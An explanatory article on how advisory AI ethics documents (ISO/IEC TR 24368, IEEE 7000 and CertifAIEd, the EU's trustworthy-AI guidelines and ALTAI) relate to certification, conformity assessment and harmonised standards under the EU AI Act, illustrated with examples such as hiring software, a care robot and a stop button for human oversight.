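# From technical reports to certifiable requirements: how AI ethics standards enter regulation and conformity assessment

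## How an advisory document can become a legal requirement

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out an agreed way of making, testing or managing something. The main international work on artificial intelligence takes place in SC 42, a joint committee of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, founded a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. These and other organisations have published many documents on AI ethics, bias and trustworthiness, but much of this material only informs or advises. A company can follow such a document fully and still have no certificate, because the document contains no requirements that the company could fail to meet.

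A standard has no legal force of its own, even if its wording is strict. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the law that governs European standard-setting, defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A standard gains force when, for example, a customer writes it into a contract or a legislator attaches a consequence to following it. Advice on AI ethics therefore binds no one until somebody rewrites it so that an outsider can tell whether a company or a system meets it, and somebody with authority attaches consequences to meeting it.

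### Document types and verbs

An ISO technical report (TR) collects information, such as survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art, and contains no requirements. A technical specification (TS) covers a subject that is still developing or for which ISO's members cannot yet agree on a full standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use, gathers feedback and may later turn it into an International Standard. International Standards also include codes of practice and guideline standards. If one contains only guidance, nothing can be certified against it, as with a technical report.

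A European standard carries the letters EN, and its draft carries prEN. Three organisations can adopt one, CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI, and they can either write the text themselves or take over an ISO text in full. Regulation 1025/2012 defines a "technical specification" as any document that prescribes technical requirements for a product, process, service or system, so in EU law every standard is a technical specification. ISO uses the same term differently, as the name of one of its own document types.

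In a standards document, the verb determines whether a provision is binding: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). Drafters also classify each clause as normative, meaning that anyone claiming conformity must follow it, or informative, meaning that it only explains.

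Ignoring a recommendation can still be risky. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in a German newsletter on workplace safety standards, warned that a judge or contract partner might conclude that a firm knew of the non-binding content and should have followed it. They advised committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving the matter out.

### One sentence on fairness, written three ways

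A technical report on software that ranks job applicants might say, "Training data in which some groups are scarce can lead to a system that ranks members of those groups too low." This is true and useful, but an auditor could do little more than ask whether the development team had read it, because it doesn't specify any action that someone could fail to take.

Rewritten as a recommendation, the statement might read, "The provider should compare selection rates between groups before releasing the system." (In EU terms, the provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market.) This names a specific act, so an auditor can ask to see the comparison or ask why there isn't one. But a provider that skipped the comparison because it seemed too expensive can still claim to conform.

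An auditable requirement takes more words: "Before each release the provider shall measure the selection rate of every group named in the test plan, shall record the results, and shall not release the system if any group's rate is below the minimum that the provider has set and justified in the risk file." The auditor can ask for the test plan and its date, the test data, the results for the version on sale, the written justification of the minimum, and the release record. If the results are missing or come from an older version, the provider has not met the requirement.

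An advisory document needs more than the verb "shall" to become a certifiable requirement. "The system shall be fair" has the form of a requirement, but two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on it in good faith. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, says that documents containing only guidance cannot support a legal presumption and that a mass of abstract, open-ended requirements would be highly counterproductive.

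The checkable sentence also leaves out part of what fairness means. It covers only selection rates, so it doesn't help an applicant whom the software rejects for an absurd reason if the applicant's group does well on average. It also leaves the provider to choose the minimum. This is hard to avoid in a standard meant for all kinds of AI. Bisconti and Galisai argue that such standards cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose adding sector-specific profiles that supply the figures. Without such a profile, an auditor can confirm that the provider chose a minimum, justified it and kept to it, but has much less basis for judging whether it was the right one.

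### Who checks, and what they check

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, sorts it by who does the checking. If the maker of the hiring software examines it, that is a first-party activity, even if the maker pays an outside consultant to do the work under the maker's control. If a bank that wants to buy the software examines it, the bank is a second party because it has an interest as a user. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the software as a user.

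Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure, for instance by running 10,000 past applications through the software and computing selection rates. An audit is broader. The auditor gathers relevant information, which may include test results, records and interviews, and evaluates it objectively to find out how far the object meets requirements fixed beforehand. Neither activity leads to a certificate until someone reviews the findings, decides whether they demonstrate conformity and then issues a statement.

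A statement of conformity is called a declaration (in everyday language, a self-declaration) when the provider issues it and a certification when a third party does. Through accreditation, an accreditation body attests that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. A buyer who sees the word "certified" on a website cannot tell from that alone whether anyone has checked the certifier. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity conveys assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. The issuer can suspend or withdraw it, for instance when the object no longer meets the requirements.

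It also matters what is being assessed, which can be a product, a process, a service, a person or a whole organisation. A certifier who assesses how a company manages AI looks at its policies, division of responsibilities and records, and may sample a few projects. The resulting certificate covers how the company works and is not a verdict on its hiring software. According to the Joint Research Centre, existing international standards also tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while EU law is concerned with the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A firm could therefore manage every risk to its own reputation well and still sell a system that treats job applicants badly.

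### The European method and the AI Act

In 1985 the EU adopted the New Approach to product law. Under this approach, legislators set only essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve, and leave the technical detail to European standards. A harmonised standard is one that any of the three European standardisation organisations adopts at the Commission's request for applying such a law.

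The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, applies this method to artificial intelligence. It prohibits a few practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems, such as those that interact with people, and leaves most systems alone. Its strictest duties fall on high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring and law enforcement. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and technical documentation, give information to deployers (those who use a system professionally), allow for human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment under Article 43 before the system goes on the market. The EU has since postponed the start dates for the high-risk duties. Much of this was already familiar in product law, but the Joint Research Centre counts fundamental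 rights among the new elements that risk management standards must now cover.

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a European Commission decision that sets out what the standard must cover and when it is due. The Commission first consults the standards bodies and the EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. The standards bodies then have one month to say whether they accept. The Commission issued a request for AI in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and an amended one in 2025. In its published answers, the Commission lists ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

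Experts who join through their national standards bodies draft the standards in JTC 21 and its working groups. They can use an older advisory document as source material. The European Commission prefers to build on international standards, and asks for new ones where the international text does not match the law. Its officials attend without a vote. The Commission described their role when the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into AI standards in September 2025. Seven officials were registered as observers and counsellors; they explained the law and commented on drafts but wrote none of the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

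The drafters also prepare Annex ZA, a table that matches the clauses of the standard to articles of the law. For the hiring software, one row might pair a clause on testing datasets for bias with the AI Act's article on data. Bisconti and Galisai want this mapping to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague table weakens the legal protection and makes litigation more likely.

When the draft is ready, it goes out to public enquiry, where any stakeholder can comment and national standards bodies collect the comments and vote. A formal vote on the final text follows. Since a 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to adopt a requested standard, so a company whose staff helped to draft the text has no vote of its own at this point. If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC can publish the text as an EN. Companies can buy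 the standard, follow it and write it into contracts, but it has no legal effect under the AI Act yet.

Before a standard can gain legal effect, the Commission has to review it. In other sectors the Commission has often relied on outside consultants, but for the AI Act it chose its own AI Office, with help from the Joint Research Centre. The reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text must be consistent with the law without interpreting it or repeating it unsuitably, must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and must contain tests that others can reproduce. A requirement such as "The system shall be fair" would fail. Requirements should also concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. This criterion fits AI less well, because the AI Act itself demands a quality management system, which concerns how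 the company works.

If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish its reference in the Official Journal of the EU without delay. The standard's legal effect starts with this publication, called citation. Under rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, the cited standard also counts as part of EU law. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. By December 2026, one standard for the AI Act had been cited, EN 18286 on quality management. Where standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" instead.

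The procedure is slow. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also set clearer deadlines and clarify when common specifications may be used in place of standards. It was still under debate in early December, and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms in standard-setting, and two allied associations were asking for stronger representation of such firms.

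### What a presumption of conformity does

If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its published answers, the Commission explains that this presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, who can still try to disprove conformity. The Commission slightly overstated the effect in its reply to the Ombudsman, where it wrote that manufacturers who rely on such a standard are "automatically deemed compliant". Bisconti and Galisai stress that providers must still comply with the law itself.

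Suppose two companies sell hiring software. The first follows a cited standard on data quality and keeps the evidence, so an authority that suspects a breach of the AI Act's data rules has to show that the system still falls short. The second uses its own method, which is legal because standards are voluntary, but it has to defend that method point by point. Neither gains a presumption of conformity on human oversight, because the data standard does not cover it and Annex ZA has no row for it. If the first company claims to follow the standard but its test records show otherwise, it has no presumption to rely on.

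### Certificates, audits and laws that name a document

Citation makes a voluntary text close to binding, because a provider who ignores it has to prove compliance another way. Advice on AI ethics can also lead to certification or audits, whether or not a law requires them. Large customers may enforce certification themselves by refusing to buy from suppliers that lack a certificate for their management of AI. New York City, by contrast, passed a law requiring audits of certain automated hiring tools.

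A legislature can also name an existing document in a statute as a benchmark for responsible conduct, as some US states have done with voluntary frameworks for managing AI risk. The document then gains legal weight even though its text still says "should" rather than "shall", and regulators and courts must decide what counts as complying with a recommendation.

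## The ISO report on AI ethics and the IEEE standard for ethical design

SC 42's technical report ISO/IEC TR 24368 (2022) surveys the ethical and societal concerns AI raises. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes standards, wrote IEEE 7000 (2021), which sets out steps for a design team to follow when addressing ethical problems in technology. An auditor can check a project against IEEE 7000 but not against TR 24368, although neither document specifies which design is ethical.

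### What TR 24368 contains

ISO/IEC (2022) published the report in August 2022. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged the following year as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023). The scope clause describes the document as a high-level overview for technologists, regulators, interest groups and society at large, and as "not intended to advocate for any specific set of values".

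TR 24368 begins with common sources of ethical problems, such as unauthorised data collection, biased training data, and too little understanding of a system's effects on society after its release. It then introduces three schools of moral philosophy. Virtue ethics names character traits to pursue or avoid, utilitarianism favours whatever does the most good and least harm, and deontology applies rules fixed beforehand, such as equality of opportunity. The report notes a weakness in each. Utilitarian reasoning can justify harming some people for the good of the rest, fixed rules can fail in a new setting, and calling a system "honest" means little without a mechanism that makes it so. TR 24368 has a similar limitation, since it supplies a vocabulary and leaves the mechanisms to its readers.

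The core of the report is a list of 14 themes. It includes most of the familiar ones (accountability, fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, human control). Several others, such as community involvement, environmental sustainability and labour practices, come from ISO 26000, an older guide to social responsibility. The labour entry covers the crowd workers who prepare training data, content moderators, surveillance of employees, retraining for people whose jobs AI removes, and collective bargaining over AI. The report acknowledges that principles within one theme can contradict each other.

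The ISO report also gives practical advice. A company can adopt principles, list applications it will never build, train its staff, and set up a review body that records its decisions as precedents. For a single decision, the report describes a sequence in which reviewers identify the ethical issue, gather facts, compare possible actions, decide, and later look back at the outcome.

### Why nobody can audit against it

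Almost all of this advice uses the verb "can", so it only describes possibilities. The advice on the environment, for example, is that "An organization can commit to substantially reduce greenhouse gas emissions". A company that refuses to make this commitment is still acting consistently with the sentence. Human oversight of high-risk systems "can also take the form of a requirement" to have a qualified person authorise decisions, but "requirement" here only describes something that somebody else might impose.

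Changing "can" to "shall" would not be enough to turn the ISO report into certifiable requirements. The report defines fairness partly as respect for "established facts, societal norms and beliefs", with a note that views of fairness vary across cultures, generations and political opinions. An auditor would have to choose whose norms to apply. The safety items include ensuring that AI systems work as intended "in all scenarios", which no finite set of tests could establish.

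This is difficult to avoid because SC 42 decided not to advocate values, and a requirement on fairness has to favour some idea of fairness over others. The report isn't entirely neutral, since it describes international human rights as fundamental moral principles, but it says only that they "can serve as a guiding framework".

A company could still derive a checkable requirement from it. The authors suggest writing principles as clear statements of what the organisation can or cannot do. If a maker of hiring software published the rule "We do not analyse applicants' faces", an auditor could test its products against it. But the company would have written the requirement itself and could later remove it.

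### Two follow-ups: more guidance, and requirements for a person

In May 2023 SC 42 opened a ballot on a more practical document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations*. The proposal was for a full International Standard, but in September ISO/IEC registered the project as a technical specification, TS 22443. The committee-draft stage closed only in October 2025, and on 18 May 2026 ISO/IEC recorded the project as ready for formal approval. ISO/IEC's latest catalogue entry lists TS 22443 as a draft in the approval phase.

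TS 22443 is meant to help organisations identify and address societal concerns throughout the life of AI systems that could harm people. It extends existing standards on governance, management systems and impact assessment. A technical specification may contain requirements, but the title and scope of this one refer only to guidance, so it will probably give companies better advice but not a basis for certification. The change from International Standard to technical specification made little difference to this, because the original proposal was also for guidance.

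The European committee, JTC 21, wrote requirements for the people who give ethical advice. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that national members had approved the draft, CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), with comments. The draft, numbered prEN 18274, has since been published as EN 18274:2026. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), took effect on 17 August 2026. Its catalogue entry lists no associated EU directive or regulation, and complying with the standard gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

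The 2025 draft describes eleven competences, including stakeholder management, telling ethical concerns from legal ones, ethics-based auditing and mediation. For each competence, an ethicist "shall be able to demonstrate" the relevant knowledge through qualifications and experience, and the relevant skills through the ability to carry out the tasks. The drafters intended the text as a basis for a certification scheme, but they set no levels of proficiency, so whoever runs such a scheme must decide how much skill in ethical reasoning is enough.

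The draft also limits the ethicist's authority. AI ethicists are primarily advisers, and the organisation's leadership and relevant stakeholders make the final decision. An internal committee must carry out moral deliberation, and one ethicist may never do it alone. The ethicist's contract must secure the independence needed for the job, but the organisation has complete discretion over what the job includes. Suppose a company that makes hiring software employs a certified ethicist, who warns that the product treats older applicants unfairly, and management releases it anyway. The ethicist's certificate is still accurate, but an applicant can learn nothing about the software from it.

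The Austrian standards body already certifies people who can support AI projects, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award for Digital Humanism*. It assesses them mainly on the international edition of IEEE 7000, with some elements of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

### How IEEE 7000 turns values into design

IEEE approved its standard in June 2021. The ISO/IEC committee for software and systems engineering, SC 7, later adopted the text through a fast-track procedure, and it appeared in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle management — Part 7000* (2022). It applies to all kinds of products and services, not only AI.

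The standard consists of five processes. For each one it specifies a purpose, outcomes, activities and tasks, inputs and outputs, which gives an auditor specific things to ask for. The central idea, as IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021) summarises it, is traceability: a reader should be able to follow an ethical value from the first description of the system through the requirements and into the design. (IEEE SA is the IEEE Standards Association, the part of IEEE that publishes its standards.)

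One use the standard mentions is a care robot for a nursing home. Suppose the robot patrols at night to look for residents who have fallen. The details that follow are invented.

1. **Concept of operations and context exploration.** The team describes how and where the robot will work and whom it will affect. Residents and night nurses deal with it directly. Visitors and cleaners do not, but its camera may record them too.
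2. **Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation.** The team asks these people what they hope for and fear, with ethical theories as an aid. A question about benefits and harms brings up quick help after a fall, and also the shame of being filmed undressed. A question about duties brings up a nurse's conviction that nobody should enter a bedroom without knocking. The team sorts the answers under values such as safety, privacy and dignity, and ranks them.
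3. **Ethical requirements definition.** The team turns the values into ethical value requirements, for instance "The robot shall detect falls without letting anyone see a resident undressed." From this it derives a requirement that an engineer can build and test: "The robot shall store and transmit no images from bedrooms."
4. **Ethical risk-based design.** The team compares designs and looks for ways in which each could still damage a value. A depth sensor, which measures distances and takes no photographs, protects privacy but might miss a resident who has slid down behind the bed. The team adds a pressure mat beside the bed and records why it chose the mat over a camera.
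5. **Transparency management.** The manufacturer tells residents and families what the robot detects and keeps its reasons available to those entitled to see them.

An auditor can then trace the pressure mat back through the risk analysis and the requirement to the interviews with residents. If the finished robot has a bedroom camera with no recorded reason for it, the auditor has a finding. IEEE 7000 uses ethical theories as tools for a task that produces written results, while TR 24368 covers similar theories as background reading.

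The method depends on knowing where the system will operate. IEEE considers it less usable for generic products, such as a computer chip or an all-purpose camera system, and more suitable for an AI chat system with a particular use, such as medical advice. By the same reasoning, it fits a general-purpose AI model poorly, because the developer cannot interview the stakeholders of uses that nobody has thought of yet. Following the standard also gives a company no legal protection, since IEEE warns that complying with its standards does not constitute compliance with any regulatory requirement.

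### The CertifAIEd programme

IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme for AI products. The programme uses its own criteria, which grew out of an earlier IEEE project on certifying autonomous systems, so a certified product does not necessarily meet IEEE 7000. Both include the "Case for Ethics", a dossier in which a developer argues that its system is ethically acceptable and attaches the evidence. The dossier appears in an informative annex of IEEE 7000, whereas CertifAIEd requires developers to submit one.

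IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) describes the four sets of criteria. The transparency criteria cover the disclosure of choices made in development and operation. The accountability criteria are based on the idea that people and organisations remain responsible for what their algorithms do. The algorithmic bias criteria aim to prevent systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes, and the privacy criteria protect the private sphere of individuals and groups.

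An assessment need not use all four. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification*, the developer and IEEE-authorised experts first agree on the scope, then rate the system's ethical risks and choose criteria to match. IEEE SA says that once the developer submits its Case for Ethics, an authorised certifier reviews it independently, writes a report and issues the certificate.

The first system to go through the process belonged to Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility owned by the City of Vienna. Dietmar Schabus, the company's data scientist, described the pilot in IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*. The system sorts customer emails. An energy subsidiary receives more than 1,000 a day, and an employee used to spend whole working days assigning them to about 15 categories. The company trained a classifier on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already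 sorted. An employee still reads every email and decides what to do about it.

Five IEEE experts rated how likely the classifier was to undermine each of 26 values, including dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination. They put it in a low-risk class and judged the accountability criteria most relevant. Wiener Stadtwerke then had to supply evidence on 43 of the accountability criteria. Some were technical, such as error analysis and the handling of false positives, and others were organisational, such as human authority and the avoidance of delay and indifference. In slides published by Digital Austria (2022), the company says its evidence included data analyses, screenshots, organisation charts and minutes of meetings. The finished Case for Ethics ran to about 150 pages. The experts reported how far the system met each criterion, suggested improvements, and confirmed that it deserved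 certification.

IEEE announced the result in November 2021 under a headline calling Vienna the first city in the world to certify its implementation of AI ethics. The experts had assessed one low-risk email sorter against part of one of the four sets of criteria. In the same announcement, Peter Weinelt, a deputy director general, gave data security and data protection as the reason for having the program certified, and IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™* still includes the remark. Yet the criteria came from the accountability set, not the privacy set. Some of the 43 criteria may touch on data protection, but Schabus's article doesn't list them, and a reader considering the framework asked below the article what they were.

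Digicust, an Austrian company that automates customs clearance, holds a certificate whose scope is better documented. TÜV SÜD (2024), a German testing and certification company, announced it in October 2024 as its first under the programme. According to Digicust, the assessment took about a year and considered accountability, privacy, algorithmic bias and transparency. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification* names the product (DEXTER IDP, version 06.2024) and states that it was "found to comply with all applicable requirements", as detailed in a report issued to the company. It adds that IEEE gives no warranty and accepts no liability. The certificate does not specify which requirements applied or how comfortably the product met them.

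IEEE keeps a registry of certified products, and buyers have to distinguish its entries from products with a weaker label. Under a licensing scheme described in IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*, trained individuals can assess a product and let it carry the words "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". The listing costs the company $499 a year, and a later upgrade to full certification costs $2,999. IEEE states that these assessments do not meet the requirements for certification, but the logos share a name. IEEE SA reported that the programme had also certified 167 people in 28 countries by November 2024.

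### Whether a process can certify ethics

On the programme's main product page, IEEE describes its product certification as an assessment of the "ethicality" of an application, but on its European site it describes the certification as an assessment of "the ethics governance" during design and implementation. The European description is closer to what happened in Vienna. The experts examined technical matters such as error analysis, but much of the evidence concerned how the company made and supervised the system.

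Good governance can still produce a harmful product. The maker of the care robot could interview every resident, record that most of them object to cameras in their bedrooms, rank lower staffing costs above privacy, and install the cameras. Its records might still be complete and every design choice traceable. IEEE 7000 does not prescribe what is ethical, and IEEE concedes that using it "cannot guarantee that the system as designed and subsequently built is ethical". IEEE says the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who apply the standard, and on whether the organisation follows their recommendations.

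IEEE replies that the process makes value choices visible to users, auditors, potential certifiers and government agencies, and that organisations assume accountability for them. This is a substantial benefit. A nursing home could see from the file, before buying the robot, that the manufacturer had overruled the residents, and a regulator could ask who approved that decision. Without such a process, a manufacturer might have installed the same cameras without asking anyone and left no record of the choice. Some managers may also hesitate to sign a document that ranks staffing costs above residents' privacy in bed.

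The reply works only if outsiders can read the reasoning, so it supports IEEE 7000 as a design method better than it supports a certificate. Digicust's certificate refers to a report issued to the company. In Vienna, too, the detailed judgments on the 43 criteria went to Wiener Stadtwerke, while the public got a mark and a press release. Such a certificate is reasonable evidence that independent experts looked at how a developer dealt with certain ethical issues in a particular system, but weak evidence that the people affected would accept the result.

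In November 2024, IEEE SA announced a joint specification intended as the basis for an AI trust label, with graded results on six principles instead of a single pass or fail. Publishing the grades would help a nursing home choosing a robot, for example, to notice a low grade for privacy and ask about the cameras, even if the robot did well on everything else.

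## The EU ethics guidelines and the AI Act

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group received more than 500 comments on a first draft and presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements. These concern human control over the system, its safety and technical reliability, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, accountability, and the well-being of society and the environment.

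The experts used the word "requirement" more loosely than a standards committee would. Companies did not have to meet the seven requirements, and no certifier could have verified that a company met them. Six have since become binding law, at least in part, for high-risk systems, and the Commission has ordered technical standards on the same subjects. The seventh, societal and environmental well-being, has mostly stayed voluntary.

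### A list of questions

The guidelines contained a trial version of an assessment list, which the Commission piloted in the second half of 2019 with fifty in-depth company interviews and two public questionnaires. In July 2020 the group published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). It is a self-assessment with several pages of questions under the seven headings, answered by a team that might include developers, lawyers, procurement officers and the staff who will use the system. Before starting, the team should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment covering discrimination, children's rights, data protection and freedom of expression.

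An auditor could check the answers to some of the questions. For example, a team that says it hired people to look for weaknesses by attacking its system should have a report of the results. Others have no answer that an outsider could check, such as whether the team took measures to ensure that the system "does not negatively impact democracy". Many begin with "Did you consider", and a team can truthfully answer yes after a short conversation.

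The questions on fairness are unusually probing, and an organisation that took them seriously would learn a good deal about its product. They cover whether the team considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one, consulted the affected communities about the right definition, and has a metric for the definition it chose.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI meant the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) for flexible use, so organisations may pick the elements they find relevant, skip the rest and add their own. The list sets no pass mark. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements of the EU ethics guidelines, and it accepts no liability.

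### What the AI Act took up

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nine months after ALTAI appeared. A recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) in the final Act refers to the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". The binding rules for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system, and Article 17, which concerns the provider's quality management. They follow a different order from the guidelines because legislators organised them by what a provider must do or produce.

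The table below pairs the two lists by subject, because the Act does not match them itself. The table also includes the deliverables that the Commission has requested from CEN and CENELEC.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main AI Act provisions for high-risk systems | Deliverable requested |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 (human oversight) | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9 (risk management); Article 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Risk management; accuracy; robustness; cybersecurity |
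| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 (data and data governance); privacy remains mainly a matter for data protection law | Governance and quality of datasets |
| Transparency | Article 11 (technical documentation); Article 12 (logging); Article 13 (information for deployers) | Logging; transparency; none specifically for documentation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 (bias in datasets); Article 9 (risks to fundamental rights) | Governance and quality of datasets; risk management |
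| Societal and environmental well-being | None in Articles 9 to 15 or 17; voluntary codes under Article 95 | None |
| Accountability | Article 17 (quality management); Articles 9, 11 and 12 | Quality management; risk management; logging |

A tenth deliverable, on conformity assessment, supports Article 43. It has no single counterpart in the guidelines, although the accountability section of ALTAI includes questions about auditing.

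Legislators often narrowed the subjects they kept. ALTAI's transparency questions include whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users and whether it continually surveys them to check that they understand. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to inform the deployer, which for hiring software is the employer. A rejected applicant has to rely on Article 86, which gives people affected by certain decisions a separate right to an explanation. The Act treats fairness largely as a matter of data. Article 10 requires providers to examine their datasets for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not require them to discuss the meaning of fairness with anyone.

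### What stayed voluntary

ALTAI's questions on societal and environmental well-being cover energy use and carbon emissions, jobs, and democracy. The employment questions are fairly concrete and cover whether the organisation informed and consulted workers and their representatives in advance, whether the system could erode workers' skills, and whether the organisation offered retraining.

Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17 of the AI Act contain no specific duty to inform, consult or retrain workers. Article 26 does require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It does not require consultation or retraining, though other labour law may.

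The rest was left to voluntary codes of conduct. Under Article 95, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission's AI Office and the member states must facilitate codes for the voluntary application of further requirements. The codes can draw on the EU's ethical guidelines and cover environmental sustainability, with clear objectives and performance indicators. Because the article binds only public authorities, a company that never signs a code breaks no rule. An individual provider or deployer can also draw up its own code, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

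Parts of the fairness requirement are also voluntary under the AI Act. Recital 165, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, encourages companies to involve trade unions, consumer organisations and other stakeholders in design and to build diverse development teams "on a voluntary basis". The same recital covers accessibility for disabled people, but providers of high-risk systems are also legally required to follow existing EU accessibility law.

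*Article 40 harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* also requires the Commission to request documents on "reporting and documentation processes" that would help to reduce the energy and other resources a high-risk system consumes. None of the ten deliverables in the current request covers this, and the Bundesnetzagentur notes that detailed requirements for documenting the energy efficiency of AI do not exist yet. Any such requirements will concern reporting and documentation, so a provider could presumably comply with them while running a very wasteful system.

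### The stop button, before and after

One question in ALTAI became a legal requirement in the Act almost word for word. ALTAI includes a question about whether the organisation ensured "a 'stop button' or procedure to safely abort an operation when needed". According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

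ALTAI is meant for anyone who develops, deploys, buys or uses AI, and they decide whether and when to ask themselves its question about a stop button. Article 14 places a duty on providers of high-risk systems, who must fulfil it before putting the system on the market, although the person who presses the button will usually work for the deployer. Legislators postponed the start date in 2026, and the duty now applies to hiring software from 2 December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives this date for all systems in the same part of the Act.

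A team using ALTAI can answer "yes" without writing anything down, but under the Act the provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures, and an authority can demand to see it. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment. For hiring software, the provider can do this itself, so an independent body might not check the stop button until something has gone wrong.

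There is no fine for ignoring ALTAI, but Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements* notes that a breach of Article 14 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

The legal text is still too vague to test a product against. Suppose an employer stops the hiring software halfway through the applications. The software could pass the remaining ones to a human recruiter, or it could leave them unranked at the bottom of the list, where nobody will read them. Both count as a halt, and the second may look safe to an engineer mainly worried about losing data. Providers have further discretion because the overseers must have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

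A standard should fill this kind of gap. The Joint Research Centre thinks it may be impossible to prescribe oversight measures for every system. It expects the standard to specify how providers should select and implement measures and test whether they work, with human participants where necessary. For the hiring software, testers might have recruiters use the system and press stop, then check what happens to the unranked applicants.

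Binding wording is also not always stronger in substance. ALTAI includes a question on whether the organisation put procedures in place to prevent users from over-relying on the system. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely. Awareness is a rather weak protection against a bias, and a provider might satisfy the article with an on-screen warning. Whether that is enough will depend on the standard and eventually on the courts.

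### The order to CEN and CENELEC

The Commission published the *Draft Standardisation Request* in December 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Drafted European Commission standardisation request regarding artificial intelligence*, the draft gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 January 2025. The Commission adopted the request on 22 May 2023 as decision C(2023)3215, more than a year before the AI Act became law. Because there was no Act yet for a harmonised standard to give effect to, the Commission asked for "European standards" in support of EU policy on AI.

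CEN and CENELEC accepted the standardisation request, and in September 2024 they reported significant delays. The Commission first planned to amend the request, as the *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) shows, but the changes were so numerous that it repealed the old decision and issued a new one, C(2025)3871, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). In the new decision, the Commission refers to the final Act and asks for harmonised standards.

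The list of ten deliverables stayed the same. In nine areas, CEN and CENELEC must produce at least one harmonised standard and can add other documents where necessary. For conformity assessment, another type of document is enough. The list has no separate item for technical documentation, which they have to cover in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

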